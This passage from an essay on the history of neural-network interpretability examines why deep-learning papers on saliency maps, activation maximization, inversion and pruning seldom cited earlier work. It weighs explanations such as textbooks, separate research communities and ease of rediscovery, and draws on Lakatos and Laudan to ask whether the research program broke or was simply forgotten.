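Six of the seven papers are about neural networks and depend on backpropagation, but only Montavon and colleagues cite the 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues. The missing citations don't show that the other researchers were unaware of it.

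If the early analysis methods had also become common knowledge, researchers would probably have used them without comment, as they used backpropagation, rather than presenting them as contributions. But Erhan and colleagues called activation maximization new, and Simonyan and colleagues listed their saliency map among three contributions while crediting Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique. Incorporation therefore explains why nobody cited a source for the gradient itself, but not why nobody cited one for the idea of using the gradient to score inputs.

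Later researchers probably learned some of the older methods from textbooks rather than from the original papers. Four of the seven reference lists include Bishop's book, which is cited on pruning inputs, training a network to act as an inverse, and computing gradients. Its section on the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs explains that they measure local sensitivity, so a student could learn the calculation there without reading Ruck or Zurada. Baehrens and colleagues cited Bishop's book and a 1998 chapter of practical advice to support their claim that the neural network literature had only scored inputs over whole datasets. Neither source is likely to mention Klimasauskas's plots or Baxt's study of individual patients.

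### Separate communities

Many of the early studies appeared in theses at an Air Force institute, in medical journals, and at conferences on circuits or brain imaging, where deep learning researchers had little reason to look. The early work on bond ratings and heart attacks was also described in terms of those applications, so its relevance to networks that process photographs is easy to miss.

Hansen and Rieger give an example from further away. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics by applying about 200 rules. Its developers took it for granted that doctors would accept advice only if it came with convincing explanations, so MYCIN could answer questions about why it asked for a fact and how it reached a conclusion. A 1993 review of later systems of this kind listed five requirements for explanations:

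- they should represent what the system actually does
- users should be able to understand them
- they should contain enough detail to justify the decision
- they should not add too much to the cost of building the system
- they should not slow it down much.

Hansen and Rieger match the first three requirements to Lipton's 2016 list of trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. The match takes some interpretation. For instance, they equate causality with sufficient detail, though a detailed explanation need not describe causes. Anyone who thinks carefully about explanations is likely to arrive at some of these requirements, so the overlap is weak evidence that reading the 1993 review would have saved Lipton much work. The two requirements about overhead are a better example of ideas that were lost, since Hansen and Rieger find that recent papers give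 them little attention.

Distance between fields cannot explain every omission. Baehrens and colleagues cited work from 1988 and 1992 on explaining expert systems, but did not cite the derivative scores from the same years, which were much closer to their own method. Zeiler and Fergus worked in the same department at New York University as LeCun and thanked him for helpful discussions. Their paper does not mention LeCun's Optimal Brain Damage, although both papers measure what happens to a network when something is removed.

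The communities had at least some contact by 2019, when Hansen, who had co-written the 1995 brain-scan paper, edited a book on explainable AI with Müller, Vedaldi and two others.

### People who worked in both periods

Among the few papers in the table, those with an experienced author do not cite more early work, as we would expect if methods were lost because one generation retired and another took over. Three of the seven papers have Bengio or Müller, who were both already researchers in the 1990s, as an author. Two of the 113 references in those papers are to early work on analysing networks, and Müller was an author of one of the two. Mahendran, Vedaldi, Dosovitskiy and Brox all began their careers after 2000, and 12 of the 65 references in their two papers are to such work.

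Seven papers are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the two by younger researchers both concern inversion, which had kept its name. But the pattern is plausible, because a newcomer has to search for earlier work, while someone with 20 years in the field may rely on memory or consider an old trick too minor to mention.

Researchers kept citing LeCun's work on pruning, and in their account of the earlier period, Baehrens and colleagues relied on the 1998 chapter LeCun co-wrote. Here too, having veterans in the field evidently did not ensure that others learned about methods those veterans had not worked on.

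### Ease of rediscovery

Whether later researchers cited a method's source seems to depend more on the length of its derivation than on who was still active in the field. The input gradient and activation maximization take little more than backpropagation, so deriving them again may take less time than finding the original paper. The update in Optimal Brain Surgeon takes a long derivation, which is less work to look up than to redo, and the researchers who used it after 2015 cited its source.

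The evidence of reinvention is uneven, because someone who reinvents a complicated method may be more likely to discover the original before publishing. Merton noted that researchers often abandon a project when they learn that someone else has finished it, and those cases don't show up in reference lists. Molchanov and colleagues probably derived their gate score without knowing the 1989 version, so reinvention happened even in pruning, where most people did cite early work.

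### A broken program or a forgetful one

This record could mean that the analysis of trained networks ended as a research program in the late 1990s and deep learning researchers started another, or that a single program continued throughout but its members forgot earlier work. Which is right depends partly on what makes work part of the same program.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that a research program has a hard core of assumptions, which its members keep when they meet difficulties, and a heuristic, which is a shared plan for which problems to work on next. He allowed that a program may decline for years and then recover. Neural network research as a whole fits this description well. Its members kept the idea that a network can learn useful internal representations by gradient descent, even while most machine learning researchers had lost interest.

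The analysis methods fit Lakatos's idea of a research program less well. Researchers in both periods assumed that they could learn about a fixed network by differentiating it or removing parts of it, but this was more a technique than a claim anyone had to defend. Their plans also differed, because researchers who ranked inputs in 1994 usually went on to delete some of them, while those who made saliency maps in 2013 usually tried to make clearer ones. By Lakatos's standard, the work on gradient scores therefore belonged to two programs, though both used the same formula.

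Larry Laudan, a critic of Lakatos, objected that even the central assumptions of a scientific tradition change over time. He described a research tradition as a set of general assumptions about what a field studies and which methods suit it. A tradition stays the same if most of these assumptions survive each change, and he judged traditions by the problems they solve. This suggests that checking whether the later researchers began with the problems the earlier ones had left open is a more useful test of continuity than counting citations.

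Researchers who inverted deep networks worked on problems known from the earlier literature, at least from 2014. That year, Mahendran and Vedaldi studied networks by using the fact that several inputs can produce the same representation. Dosovitskiy and Brox likewise used the fact that a network trained to reconstruct inputs averages the possible ones. Pruning researchers also worked on earlier problems, such as the amount of computation needed to invert the Hessian.

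Deep learning papers on saliency maps mostly did not cite the earlier work. The 2013 papers do not mention the warnings from Moody and Mørch about correlated inputs, and deep learning researchers took several years to rediscover the problem. By Laudan's test this is a break in continuity, whatever the formulas have in common, because the later researchers used the calculation without the earlier knowledge of its faults.

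But calling it a broken program may overstate how unified the early work was. In the 1990s, the people who differentiated trained networks were selecting variables, steering robots, mapping brains or predicting whether pilots would resign. They had no common conference or name for what they shared, and many did not cite each other. Hansen and Rieger can describe a 50-year history of explainable AI because, once the later field existed, they had a reason to group these studies. Most of the earlier researchers saw the methods as tools for other jobs, each with its own literature.
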